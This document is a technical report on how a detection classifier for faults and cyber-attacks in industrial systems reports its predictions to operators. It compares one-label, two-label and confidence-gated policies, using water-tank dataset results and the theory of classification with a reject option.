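# One Label, Two Labels or Only Confident Labels: Reporting a Classifier's Predictions to a Human Operator

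## What a detection system can show its operator

A detection system is software that takes in measurements from a machine or a network and sorts events into classes, such as normal running, a broken part or an attack. It usually relies on a classifier, a model trained on labelled past cases, which gives each class a score between 0 and 1. The operator is the person who receives the system's report and must act on it. Operators rarely see all the scores. The system's designer chooses whether to show the most likely class, the two most likely, or a class only when its score is high enough. This choice doesn't change the model, but it does change how often the right class appears, how much the operator has to check, and how often the report misleads the operator.

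### One event, from sensor to screen

A small test rig makes the steps concrete. Merino Laso, Brosset and Puentes (2017), in *Dataset of anomalies and malicious acts in a cyber-physical subsystem*, recorded faults and attacks on two liquid tanks with two pumps, five level sensors and a controller that runs the pumps. An ultrasound sensor on the main tank divides the depth into 10,000 steps, from 0 for a full tank to 10,000 for an empty one, and a computer logs every signal ten times a second. The recordings cover normal running and 14 disturbed situations. Among these are jammed level sensors and a spoofing attack, in which an intruder on the network passes off false data as genuine. (Hindy, Brosset and colleagues (2019), in *Improving SIEM for Critical SCADA Water Infrastructures Using Machine Learning*, later used these recordings to compare several of the reporting policies described below.)

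Now imagine a simpler detector for the same rig, with only three classes: normal operation, failed sensor and spoofing attack. A pump is filling the main tank, yet the depth has stood at step 6,200 for two seconds, or twenty readings in a row. The number 6,200 means little by itself, so the software first computes features, for instance how fast the depth has changed over the last ten readings. Here the rate is zero while the pump is on. A jammed sensor would produce that pattern, and so would an intruder who keeps sending an old value. The classifier turns the features into one raw score per class and rescales the scores so that they add up to 1. Suppose they come out like this:

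failed sensor 0.55, spoofing attack 0.40, normal operation 0.05

These are the class probabilities. Whether they deserve the name is a separate question, taken up under calibration below.

### Six policies for the same numbers

The table applies six reporting policies to this event and to a clearer one, in which the classifier assigns 0.90 to a failed sensor, 0.07 to spoofing and 0.03 to normal operation. The thresholds are arbitrary.

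| Policy | Rule in this example | Event at 0.55 / 0.40 / 0.05 | Event at 0.90 / 0.07 / 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label | Show the most probable class | Failed sensor | Failed sensor |
| Always two labels | Show the two most probable classes | Failed sensor; spoofing attack | Failed sensor; spoofing attack |
| Label only above a threshold | Show the top class if it reaches 0.75 | No label | Failed sensor |
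| One label or two | Show one class if it reaches 0.75, otherwise two | Failed sensor; spoofing attack | Failed sensor |
| List of variable length | Show every class that reaches 0.10 | Failed sensor; spoofing attack | Failed sensor |
| Broader class | Show the narrowest class that reaches 0.75 | Unreliable level reading | Failed sensor |

If the first event is a spoofing attack, the one-label policy leads to a technician replacing a healthy sensor. The two-label policy also reports the attack, but on the clearer event it requires the operator to read, and perhaps rule out, an attack with a probability of 0.07. The third and fourth policies both use a confidence gate, a rule that changes or withholds the report when the highest class probability falls below a threshold.

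The fourth and fifth policies give the same output in the table but differ on more ambiguous events. With scores of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the fourth still shows two classes, while the fifth, the variable list, shows three. Such a list is called a prediction set. In *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, Xu, Guo and Wei (2025) also define a prediction set as every class whose score clears a cut-off, but they apply a confidence check first, so the output is either a refusal or a list. They set the cut-off with a form of conformal prediction, a family of methods that use held-out labelled cases to control how often lists leave out the true class.

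The broader class comes from a hierarchy of labels. *Hierarchical Selective Classification* (2024) describes a model that falls back to a less specific class when it is uncertain. The class at the top of the hierarchy is so general that reporting it amounts to giving no answer. A detector with more classes might assign 0.50 to spoofing and 0.40 to a denial-of-service attack, which floods a network with traffic, and report "network attack" at 0.90. This works well only when the hierarchy groups the classes that the model confuses. If the model confuses an attack with a broken sensor, "network attack" doesn't help, but "unreliable level reading" covers both. That label is enough for deciding whether to trust the gauge, but it is almost no help in deciding whether to call the security team.

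### Raising the alarm and naming the cause

"No label" in the table could mean two very different screens. One is blank. The other shows an alarm with the words "cause unknown".

The two screens inform different decisions, whether to raise an alarm and whether to name a cause. The first depends on the probability that something is wrong, which is 1 minus the probability of normal operation, here 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. The second depends on how that 0.95 divides between the failed sensor and the attack. If a designer has the screen show nothing unless the top class reaches 0.75, it will stay blank during this event, even though there is a 95% chance that something is wrong.

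A one-label system can also fail to raise an alarm when something is probably wrong. If an event has probabilities of 0.40 for normal operation, 0.35 for a failed sensor and 0.25 for spoofing, the system raises no alarm because normal operation is the most probable class, even though the chance that something is wrong is 0.60.

Some security systems detect suspicious activity and classify it in separate steps. *Temporal Analysis Framework for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2025) describes network detectors that first separate suspicious traffic from harmless traffic, then sort the suspicious traffic into attack types. For logins to online services, *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (Ghantasala, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2026) proposes one model that scores how unusual a login is and another that assigns a threat category. A login that the first model flags but the second cannot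 categorize still goes to response and expert review. In *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026), the system starts with an existing intrusion alert and decides only whether to attach one attack technique to it or pass it to a human analyst without one, which is known as deferral.

*Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Abed, 2026) measures how often the decision to raise an alarm and the choice of the most probable class disagree during an attack. The study uses a simulated group of oil wells with 15 instruments. Its classifier gives probabilities for normal operation, an instrument fault, an effect of the weather and an attack. The alarm goes off when 1 minus the probability of normal operation stays above a threshold for two successive windows of data. The authors set that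 threshold to allow one false alarm in twenty days. At the main simulated site, the system caught every attack in the standard test, with a median delay of 1.7 hours. "Attack" was the most probable class in only 42% of those cases when the alarm went off, and in 73% six hours later.

Some faults and attacks on single sensors were nearly indistinguishable by design, so the exact percentages reflect the simulator. The order of events, with detection before diagnosis, is more likely to hold in general, because it takes less evidence to see that a reading is off than to see why. Given these numbers, it would be sensible to show the operator the alarm at once and mark any early label for the cause as provisional.

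### False alarms, misses and wrong names

A false alarm is an alarm during normal operation. A miss is a fault or attack that raises no alarm. A system that also names causes can make a third error, which is to raise a justified alarm but name the wrong cause. A single accuracy figure does not distinguish between these three errors.

*Input-Layer Starvation* (Biswas, 2026) shows why it is useful to count misnamed attacks separately from missed ones. The study shrank detectors that sort network traffic into 34 types, setting most of their internal weights to zero so that they would fit on small devices. On the traffic types identified as blind spots in validation data, the full-size detectors gave the wrong attack name to 47% of the traffic, and those shrunk by the crudest method did so for 72%. The share of attacks that passed as harmless did not rise. An operator would still have received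 alarms for real attacks, but more of those alarms would have named the wrong attack, and there would have been about twice as many false alarms.

Two measures describe how good the names are. Top-one accuracy is the share of cases in which the most probable class is the true one, and top-two accuracy is the share in which the true class is among the two most probable. In a four-case example from the documentation of *top_k_accuracy_score*, a function in the Python library scikit-learn, the true class ranks first in two cases, second in one and last in one, so top-one accuracy is 50% and top-two accuracy is 75%.

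Top-two accuracy is always at least as high as top-one accuracy, so an increase from one to the other is not an achievement in itself. Top-two accuracy also makes systems with few classes look better. Two classes picked at random will include the true one 67% of the time if there are three classes, but 13% of the time if there are fifteen.

A detector is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, when a calibrated detector gives "failed sensor" a probability of 0.55, the event really is a failed sensor about 55% of the time. The rescaling step does not guarantee calibration, which is why Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, call the rescaled scores of neural networks pseudo-probabilities.

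An operator shown two labels with scores of 0.55 and 0.40 can read them as a 95% chance that the true class is on the list only if the sum of the top two scores is calibrated. *Calibration of Neural Networks using Splines* (Gupta, Rahimi and colleagues, 2020) defines this separately from calibration of the top score and of the second score. Suppose that, over many events with these same scores, the top label is right 55% of the time, as stated, but the second label is right only 25% of the time. The list then contains the true class in 80% of cases. The other 20% are normal operation, the third class, so false alarms are four times as common as the stated 0.05 implies.

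Good calibration does not make a detector useful, either. If 90% of events are normal, a model that always outputs the average rate of each class, including 0.90 for normal operation, is perfectly calibrated regardless of the sensor data. It has 90% top-one accuracy but misses every fault and every attack.

### Two meanings of "coverage"

The word "coverage" has two meanings in research on this subject. In work on models that may decline to answer, it is the share of cases in which the model names a class. In work on prediction sets, it is the share of cases in which the set, here the displayed list, contains the true class. Xu and colleagues use the word in both senses. From here on, this report calls the first the *answer rate* and the second the *containment rate*.

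Confusing the two meanings of "coverage" can reverse a comparison. In *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction*, Basu (2026) tested a confidence gate and a conformal list on voice assistant requests, which a model had to sort into eight intents. The tolerated error was 10% for both. The gate's "coverage" of 94.0% was the share of requests it answered, while the list's "coverage" of 90.4% was the share of requests for which it included the right intent. Since 6.3% of all requests got a wrong answer from the gate, it displayed the right intent in 94.0 − 6.3 = 87.7% of cases, fewer than the list, which used 1.67 labels on average. Which is better depends on how the output is used. Basu's system had to act on a single intent, so a list was of no use to it.

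The new terms add little for the first two policies in the table. Both have an answer rate of 100%, and their containment rates are top-one and top-two accuracy. The terms matter once a policy uses a gate or a variable-length list, because either rate can reach 100% without making the system useful. A system can get a perfect answer rate by always naming something, or a perfect containment rate by always listing every class. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) raises the containment problem for conformal lists and suggests setting a maximum length and treating any longer list as a refusal to answer. With a maximum of two, the murky event at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 would go to a person without a list.

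### From a list to a decision

Even when a short list of labels contains the correct one, the operator must still choose among them. The operator at the tank who reads "failed sensor; spoofing attack" must decide whether to replace a sensor or isolate a network. Hullman and colleagues point out that a bare prediction set does not indicate which of its members are more credible.

If the probabilities are calibrated, then over many events like the first one, an operator who always picks the first label is right 55% of the time, the same as with a one-label report. An operator who gets the two labels in no particular order and picks one at random is right in half of the 95% of cases where the list contains the true label, or 47.5%, which is worse than with one label. The second label helps only if the operator picks correctly in more than 0.55 / 0.95, or about 58%, of the cases where the true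 label is on the list. That takes information that the ranking doesn't provide, for example from a look at the tank, a maintenance record or a network log.

Sometimes the operator can act without choosing a cause. Hullman and colleagues describe a cautious strategy in which the operator considers each class on the list and takes the action whose worst outcome is the least bad. At the tank, that might mean stopping the pump and reading the level by hand, which is safe whether the sensor has failed or someone is faking its signal. Somebody still has to find out which it was before the repair can begin.

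## One label, two labels and a gate compared on a water-tank detector

Hindy and colleagues used the tank recordings for an early comparison of reporting policies. They first had classifiers report only whether something was wrong, then which component was affected, and finally a named scenario. For the named scenario, they tried one label, two labels, and a gate that adds the second label when confidence is low. The true scenario was the top label in 82% of test cases and one of the top two in 96%. They did not test the one-label or two-label report with operators, so 96% is the most an operator could achieve by choosing between the two labels, and nobody knows how close a real operator would get.

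### The rig and the recordings

The rig has a 9-litre tank with four on/off level sensors and a 7-litre tank with the ultrasound depth sensor. (Hindy and colleagues call the larger tank the main one, but Merino Laso and colleagues use that name for the smaller one.) The controller refills the larger tank when it drops below 1.25 litres and stops at 9 litres. It keeps the smaller tank between 2.1 and 6.3 litres.

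Merino Laso and colleagues recorded each of their 15 situations once, in its own file. In the "plastic bag" recording, a plastic film over the ultrasound sensor makes the depth signal noisy. In one "sensor failure" recording, someone held an on/off sensor up before the liquid had reached it; in another, someone pushed a different sensor down at random after the liquid had covered it. "Wrong connection" represents a mistake made during maintenance. The two cyber-attacks, spoofing and denial of service, came from a tool for testing the security of Modbus, the protocol the rig's devices use to exchange data. The other recordings cover blocked ultrasound readings, humidity, objects floating in the tank, and a person hitting the tanks at three strengths. The shortest of the 15 recordings lasts 17 seconds, and the longest, of normal running, lasts just over two hours.

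Each case is one reading of the controller's registers (the sensor and pump values), plus the rate at which the depth changed over the last ten readings. Hindy and colleagues kept only the first N readings of each file to stop the long recordings from dominating. They don't give N, but 2,000 fits exactly, because it leaves 15,261 cases, and a fifth of those, rounded up, is the 3,053 in their test set. The other 80% went into training. If N is 2,000, they kept roughly the first six or seven minutes of the half-hour recordings of the plastic bag and the spoofing attack.

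They tried six algorithms: logistic regression, Gaussian naive Bayes, support vector machines, k-nearest neighbours, decision trees and random forests. The last three did best. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier finds the k training cases most similar to the new one and predicts the most common class among them. A decision tree passes each case through a series of yes-or-no tests, and a random forest combines many trees.

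### What each report scored

| Report | Counts as correct if | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly or not | The yes or no is right | 94% |
| Affected component | The component is right | 82.8% |
| One scenario | The top label is right | 81.89% |
| Two scenarios | Either label is right | 95.64% |
| One scenario, or two if the top one is below 0.75 | Any displayed label is right | 91.84% |
| One scenario, or two if the top one is below 0.85 | Any displayed label is right | 95.64% |

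Hindy and colleagues prefer the last policy, because it matches the accuracy of two labels while often showing only one.

The 94% in the first row is less impressive than it looks. With 2,000 readings kept per file, only about 13% of cases are normal running, so a detector that always raised the alarm would score 87%.

The last three rows are containment rates for reports with up to two labels, so they aren't comparable with the row for one scenario. This distinction is easy to lose in a summary. The entry for Hindy and colleagues in the UK's 2021 research assessment describes the work as classifying anomalies "with >95% accuracy", which is true only if a report with two labels counts as correct when either one is right.

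### The counts behind the percentages

The paper breaks down the k-nearest-neighbour results in enough detail to rebuild the counts. Of the 3,053 test cases:

- the first label was right in 2,500 (81.89%)
- the first label was wrong but the second was right in 420
- neither label was right in 133

The first two groups total 2,920 cases, or 95.64%. So the second label was correct in about three quarters of the 553 cases where the first label was wrong.

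Of those 553 mistakes, 80 were false alarms, 101 were misses and 372, about two thirds, were justified alarms with the wrong cause. (The accuracy formula printed in the paper has no term for a wrong cause, but the 81.89% only works out if such cases count as errors.) Ignoring the named causes leaves 80 + 101 = 181 mistakes, for an accuracy of 94.1%. The separate detector that only flagged whether something was wrong did no better, so naming the cause didn't make the alarm any worse on this rig.

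### Why the 0.85 gate matches always showing two

The class probabilities of a k-nearest-neighbour classifier are normally shares of the vote, so they change in steps. With five neighbours, a class can score only 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. Raising the threshold from 0.61 to 0.79 therefore changes no reports, but raising it further to 0.81 adds a second label to every report based on a four-to-one vote.

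In the test, 1,882 votes were unanimous and 1,171 were split, 962 of them between two scenarios and 209 between three. When a vote is unanimous, the second label received no votes and is whichever class the software lists next, so it will be right only by luck. All the useful second labels therefore come from split votes, and a gate that shows a second label for every split vote should include the same useful ones as a policy that always shows two labels.

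With five neighbours, every split vote falls below the 0.85 gate and gets two labels, because the largest share a class can have in a split vote is 0.8. The same is true with four or six neighbours, where the largest shares are 0.75 and 0.83. With seven, a six-to-one vote gives a share of 0.857, which passes the gate and gets one label, so the two policies would tie only if the lone vote never went to the true class. Hindy and colleagues don't report how many neighbours they used, but five is the default in scikit-learn and is consistent with the tie. The identical 95.64% figures therefore suggest, but don't prove, that every split vote got two labels under the gate.

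The lower threshold left out some useful second labels. Its containment rate of 91.84% corresponds to about 2,804 cases, 116 fewer than with the 0.85 gate. If that rate is also for k-nearest neighbours (the paper doesn't name the algorithm) and k was five, then in each of those 116 cases four neighbours had the same wrong label and one had the right label.

A gate can also be useless, as it was for the decision tree. The tree put all its probability on a single scenario in all 3,053 cases, so no threshold would have produced a second label. Yet it was wrong at least 18% of the time, since no algorithm scored above 81.89% with one label. The random forest was more like k-nearest neighbours, spreading its probability over two or more scenarios in 43% of cases and scoring 95.55% with two labels.

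Hindy and colleagues describe a training set and a test set, but no separate data for choosing the threshold. They seem to have compared 0.75 with 0.85 on the test results and recommended the one that did better. Normally this makes the chosen threshold look better than it is. Here it probably inflates the main result only slightly, because the gate can't beat always showing two labels, and with five neighbours every threshold from 0.81 up to 1 gives identical reports. The bigger concern is whether the neighbours' votes would split in the same cases on a new recording.

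### How well the operator has to choose

The break-even calculation for the three-class detector works on these counts too. If *p* is the share of correct picks when the true label is on the list, an operator who always chooses from two labels ends up right in 2,920 × *p* cases. Accepting the first label every time gives 2,500. The break-even point is

*p* = 2,500 / 2,920 = 85.6%

Below that, the second label makes the final decision worse, even though it raised the reported accuracy from 82% to 96%.

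The threshold is this high because the first label is usually right. For every case where switching to the second label would fix a mistake, there are about six where switching would create one. An operator who caught all 420 fixable mistakes would still get fewer cases right than one who always accepted the first label if they rejected more than 420 / 2,500 = 16.8% of the correct first labels. For an operator who caught only half of the fixable mistakes, the limit would be 8.4%.

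The gate greatly lowers the standard the operator has to meet. If it catches every split vote, the operator sees one label in the 1,882 unanimous cases and chooses between two only in the other 1,171. The exact figure for that standard depends on how many of the 133 cases where neither label was right were split votes.

Break-even is between 59.5% and 64.1%, depending on how many of the 133 were split votes. If all 133 were split votes, the first label was right in 1,171 − 420 − 133 = 618 of the split cases and the list included the correct label in 618 + 420 = 1,038, so break-even is 618 / 1,038 = 59.5%. If all 133 were unanimous, the first label was right in 1,171 − 420 = 751 of the split cases and the list always included the correct label, so break-even is 751 / 1,171 = 64.1%.

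The table shows the share of all 3,053 cases that the operator would get right. The ranges in the last column come from the same 133 cases.

| Correct picks when the truth is on the list | Accept the first label | Always choose from two | Choose only on split votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 81.9% | 47.8% | 76.5–78.6% |
| 75% | 81.9% | 71.7% | 86.1–87.1% |
| 90% | 81.9% | 86.1% | 91.8–92.2% |
| 100% | 81.9% | 95.6% | 95.6% |

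The operator in the 75% row would do ten points worse than the unaided first label under one policy and four or five points better under the other, with the same model and the same skill. The containment rate is 95.64% in both cases, so it does not reflect this difference.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the two-label policy, because it assumes that the operator chooses equally well in easy and hard cases. If the screen also showed the votes, the operator would see "spoofing 100%, humidity 0%" in a unanimous case and could ignore the second label. An operator who did this every time would be following the gated policy. The operator needs to know which cases need a second look, and the gate is one way to show that.

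It's also far from obvious that a real operator would pick correctly 60% of the time on split votes, let alone 85% overall. The sensor readings were ambiguous in the split votes, and how much other evidence the operator can find depends on which two labels are on the screen.

### The pairs that get mixed up

Five pairs of scenarios account for 485 of the 553 wrong first labels. The counts come from Hindy and colleagues, but the last column is an interpretation.

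| Pair | Wrong first labels | What the operator still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Normal and sensor failure | 68 normal cases labelled sensor failure, 75 the other way | Whether to do anything at all |
| Sensor failure and wrong connection | 50 sensor failures labelled wrong connection, 69 the other way | Whether to check the sensor or the connections |
| Two floating objects and plastic bag | 53 floating-object cases labelled plastic bag, 38 the other way | Very little, since both call for a look at the ultrasound sensor |
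| Plastic bag and sensor failure | 24 plastic-bag cases labelled sensor failure, 53 the other way | Which sensor to inspect |
| Plastic bag and spoofing | 18 plastic-bag cases labelled spoofing, 37 the other way | Whether to clean a sensor or call the security team |

A second label is most useful for floating objects and the plastic bag, because the operator can go and look, and would go to the same place whichever label is right. The second label is also most reliable for these objects. It was right in 48 of the 53 misnamed cases with two floating objects.

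"Normal or sensor failure" is much worse because it leaves the operator unsure whether there is a problem at all. The classifier probably confuses the two because a stuck on/off sensor reads correctly whenever the liquid is on the matching side of it. At those moments the faulty system looks the same as a healthy one, and the classifier has only about one second of history, for the depth alone. Reporting one label or two can't fix this, but giving the classifier more history might.

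Under the two-label policy, an operator also never sees a screen that just reads "normal", even after hours of smooth running, because "normal" is a single class and any two different labels must include at least one fault or attack. "Normal; sensor failure" counts as correct in the accuracy figure when the rig is healthy, but an operator might reasonably get up and check the sensor. The gate avoids this whenever the vote for "normal" is unanimous, which seems a better argument for it than convenience.

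Spoofing is the scenario where a wrong name could do the most harm. The test set should contain about 400 spoofing cases if the split kept the scenarios in proportion. The classifier misnamed 45 of them, 37 as a plastic bag and 8 as a sensor failure. It labelled none as normal, so an alarm would have gone off each time. But the second label was correct in only 25 of the 45, the lowest rate for any scenario. In the other 20, the operator would have seen two causes, neither of them spoofing.

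It may be hard to do much better from the readings alone, because a plastic film and an intruder can both produce a strange depth signal. Network traffic could help, since an intruder may leave traces in it and a plastic film sends no messages. Hindy and colleagues used only the controller's registers. *Assessment of Cyber-Physical Intrusion Detection and Classification for Industrial Control Systems* (2022) uses recordings from a larger rig, with eight tanks, that include one process reading and an average of 2,633 network observations per second. They cover 20 cyber-attacks and nine leaks and breakdowns.

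Naming the affected component instead of the scenario gained little (82.8% against 81.89%) because it resolves only one of the five confused pairs in the table. Floating objects and the plastic bag both affect the ultrasound sensor, so grouping by component removes the 91 mistakes between them. The other four pairs involve two different components, or a component and normal running. Reporting by component also requires telling the two on/off sensors apart, whereas the scenario labels appear to group their failures together. Broader labels would have helped more if they had combined the scenarios most often confused with each other, rather than those that affect the same component.

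### How far to trust the numbers

All of this arithmetic depends on the test cases being a fair sample of the cases the detector would be used on, and there are good reasons to doubt that they are.

The biggest caveat is the split between training and test data. Each situation has only one recording, apart from the two that share the name "sensor failure". If each recording had been kept whole, the classifier could, for example, have been tested on spoofing without having trained on it. So the 80/20 split must have divided individual recordings between training and test data. Hindy and colleagues don't describe how they did this, and the notes published with their code mention a cross-validation file but not how the program forms the groups.

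If the readings were split at random into training and test sets, as is usual, about 96% of the test readings had at least one immediate neighbour in time in the training set, often only a tenth of a second away. That nearly provides the answers to a method that works by finding the most similar training case.

The classifier was probably matching readings to the recording they came from. The table of mistakes accounts for all 553 errors and includes none from seven of the scenarios, so the classifier must have got every test case in those seven right. They include the three recordings of a person hitting the tanks at low, medium and high strength, which last 39, 32 and 33 seconds. It's hard to believe that a classifier could tell how hard somebody hit a tank from one second of water-level data, with no mistakes in around 180 cases. On a new recording, accuracy would probably be lower for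 both one label and two, and the gap between them could be wider or narrower.

The test cases are also single readings, whereas an operator would deal with whole events. The 3,053 readings come from only 15 recordings. About 400 of them should be normal running, and the classifier labelled 80 of those as faults. At ten readings a second, that rate would produce two false alarms every second during normal running. This would be unworkable, so a real system would combine many readings before displaying anything. The paper doesn't test any way of combining readings, and doing so could change the break-even rates above.

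The vote shares help distinguish right predictions from wrong ones. Unanimous votes were right in 93% to 100% of cases and split votes in 53% to 64%, depending again on where the 133 cases fall. But Hindy and colleagues don't check whether the shares are calibrated.

All the named-scenario policies would fail on a new kind of fault. Hindy and colleagues acknowledge that the detector is unlikely to report a scenario missing from its training files. The outcome could be worse than a missed report, because a k-nearest-neighbour classifier always finds neighbours, however distant, and so will give the new fault a label from its training data. If the neighbours all come from one scenario, the vote is unanimous and the gate passes the wrong label as fully confident.

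### Later work on the same recordings

Ahmadi-Assalemi, Al-Khateeb and colleagues (2022), in *Super Learner Ensemble for Anomaly Detection and Cyber-risk Quantification*, returned to the dataset with a combination of nine classifiers. Their detector separates only normal from anomalous, so the study doesn't compare naming one cause with naming two. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are true with the share of anomalies caught, was 99.13%.

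Much of that score came from using more history. With readings averaged over one second, F1 was 88.41%, and the system correctly recognized 81% of normal running. Averaging over a sliding ten-second window raised F1 to 99.13% and correct recognition of normal running to 100%. Ten seconds of data should reveal more than one second does, especially for a fault that looks healthy half the time. But successive windows share nine of their ten seconds, and Ahmadi-Assalemi and colleagues set aside 30% of the data for testing after computing the windows, so many test windows would have had a near copy in the training set. The improvement is probably part real and part artefact, and their results don't show how much of it is real.

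They also trained the system on each anomaly separately, against normal running. It caught every window of the denial-of-service attack, the blocked ultrasound readings and the three hitting recordings, the same short files on which the earlier classifier had made no mistakes. It caught 92% of spoofing and 77% of the plastic bag. The 77% is surprising because Hindy and colleagues' classifier mistook the plastic bag for normal running only three times. One possible reason is that Ahmadi-Assalemi and colleagues appear to have used all 33 minutes of that recording, and the plastic may have disturbed the signal less in the later part than in the first few minutes.

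If results change this much within a single recording, they could change more between recordings. Checking this would require recording each situation again on another day, then training on the first set of files and testing on the second.

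## Withholding a label when confidence is low

The gate on the water-tank detector added a second label when the first had too few votes. A stricter gate shows no label when confidence is low and leaves the diagnosis to a person, although the alarm can still sound.

The idea of withholding a label comes from work on machines that read printed characters. In 1957 C. K. Chow worked out when such a machine should withhold a label, and his answer is still the usual starting point for a confidence gate. According to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), he solved the problem both for a fixed penalty per withheld label and for a cap on the share of labels withheld.

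### Chow's rule

Say a wrong label costs 1, a right label costs nothing, and withholding the label costs *r*. If the most probable class has probability *p*, showing it costs 1 − *p* on average, because it is wrong that often. Withholding always costs *r*. So the system should show the label when

1 − *p* ≤ *r*, which means *p* ≥ 1 − *r*

With *r* = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, so the model only has to put each case on the correct side of the threshold.

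In practice, costs are measured in minutes or money, and even a right label takes time to check. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) accounts for this with a ratio, *r*, which is the extra cost of withholding over a right label, divided by the extra cost of a wrong label over a right one. Suppose a right label takes the operator 2 minutes, a wrong one wastes 22, and finding the cause unaided takes 7. Then *r* = (7 − 2) / (22 − 2) = 0.25, and the confidence threshold should be 1 − *r* = 0.75. The cost of withholding can also vary by case, such as at night when no analyst is on duty. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets this cost depend on the input, so the threshold varies with it.

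It's easy to set *r* too low by forgetting that operators make mistakes too. If they misdiagnose 30% of the withheld cases, *r* is at least 0.3 before anyone counts their time, and the gate shouldn't be above 0.7. (Their accuracy isn't fixed, either. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, found that it depends on the message that comes with a deferred case.)

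Some errors are also worse than others. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives a general form of the rule that accounts for this. The system finds the label with the lowest expected loss and withholds it if that loss exceeds *r*, the loss from withholding. In the clearer tank event from earlier, the probabilities were 0.90 for a failed sensor, 0.07 for spoofing and 0.03 for normal operation. Suppose *r* is 0.3, calling an attack a failed sensor has a loss of 4, and every other error has a loss of 1. The expected loss of "failed sensor" is then 0.07 × 4 + 0.03 × 1 = 0.31. The other labels have higher expected losses, so the system shows no label, despite a top probability of 0.90.

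### What a gate does to a thousand cases

In this example, a calibrated detector labels 1,000 events: 400 with a top probability of 0.95, 250 at 0.85, 200 at 0.70 and 150 at 0.50. Without a gate, the expected number of correct labels is 380 + 212.5 + 140 + 75 = 807.5, so the expected accuracy is 80.75%. The table shows the results for three gates. Its last two columns give the total penalties for wrong and withheld labels.

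| Gate | Labels shown | Wrong labels shown | Accuracy of shown labels | Right labels hidden | Cost if *r* = 0.2 | Cost if *r* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 192.5 | 80.75% | 0 | 192.5 | 192.5 |
| 0.6 | 850 | 117.5 | 86.2% | 75 | 147.5 | 177.5 |
| 0.8 | 650 | 57.5 | 91.2% | 215 | 127.5 | 197.5 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 20 | 95% | 427.5 | 140 | 260 |

The gate at 0.8 raises the accuracy of the displayed labels by ten points, but 215 of the 350 labels it hides are correct. Whether that is a good trade depends entirely on *r*. At *r* = 0.2 this gate is the best of the four options, but at *r* = 0.4 it is worse than having no gate.

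Each increase in the threshold also removes fewer errors per withheld label. A threshold of 0.6 withholds 150 labels and removes 75 errors, or two labels per error. Going from 0.6 to 0.8 takes 3.3 withheld labels per error removed, and going from 0.8 to 0.9 takes 6.7. Chow derived the general relation between the error rate and the rate of withholding in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains that, in practice, withholding is most effective at first and becomes less so as the target error falls.

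A designer who can't choose a value for *r* can instead set a target error and show as many labels as possible, or set a target answer rate and make as few errors as possible. Franc and colleagues proved that all three approaches lead to the same kind of rule: show every label above some threshold, withhold every label below it and, if necessary, choose at random among the labels exactly at the threshold. For an answer rate of 50% in the example, the system shows all 400 labels at 0.95 and a random 100 of the 250 at 0.85. The expected errors are 20 + 15 = 35, or 7% of the 500 labels shown. If the designer instead sets a target error of 7%, the system also shows 500 labels, chosen in the same way.

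A hundred of those labels each have a 15% chance of being wrong, about double the target, but are still reported because the safer labels bring the average down. An operator who has heard only the 7% figure would trust these hundred labels too much.

### Reading the curve of error against answer rate

Plotting the error rate of the displayed labels against the answer rate shows the effect of every possible gate. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) named this the risk-coverage trade-off, and *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied it to deep networks. The right-hand end of the curve, at an answer rate of 100%, is the model's ordinary error rate. Raising the gate moves the system left along the curve. In the example, the error rates are 19.25%, 13.8%, 8.8% and 5% at answer rates of 100%, 85%,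 65% and 40%. If the confidence score were useless, the curve would be flat at 19.25%. The far left of a measured curve is unreliable because it is based on so few cases. With ten labels shown, one error changes the error rate by ten percentage points.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure how far a curve falls short of the one given by a perfect ordering, which ranks every right label above every wrong one. For a model with 80.75% accuracy, a perfect ordering gives no errors until the answer rate passes 80.75%. At an answer rate of 85%, its error would be 1 − 0.8075 / 0.85 = 5%, compared with 13.8% in the example.

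They trace the gap to five causes: events that are ambiguous in themselves, a model too simple for the task, scores that rank cases wrongly, chance variation in a small test set, and a remainder that covers imperfect training and changed inputs. The cause affects what to fix. If the 150 cases at 0.50 really are coin flips given the sensor data, no gate can separate right labels from wrong ones, and the money is better spent on another sensor.

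#### One number for the whole curve

Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, or AURC. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, computes AURC by adding cases one at a time, from most to least confident, and averaging the error rates measured after each addition.

But this average gives too much weight to errors near the top of the ranking. Suppose there are five cases and one error. If the error ranks first, the successive error rates are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, and their average is 0.46. Moving the error to second place lowers the average to 0.26, while moving it from fourth to fifth lowers the average only from 0.09 to 0.04.

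Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, proposed dividing the displayed errors by all cases instead of the displayed ones. Their measure, AUGRC, improves by 0.04 for each place the error moves down the ranking. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 confidence scores on five of six datasets. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, one method scored better on AURC than another despite being less accurate and worse at ranking its errors. The other method scored worse because of a few confident errors on images that were ambiguous or mislabelled.

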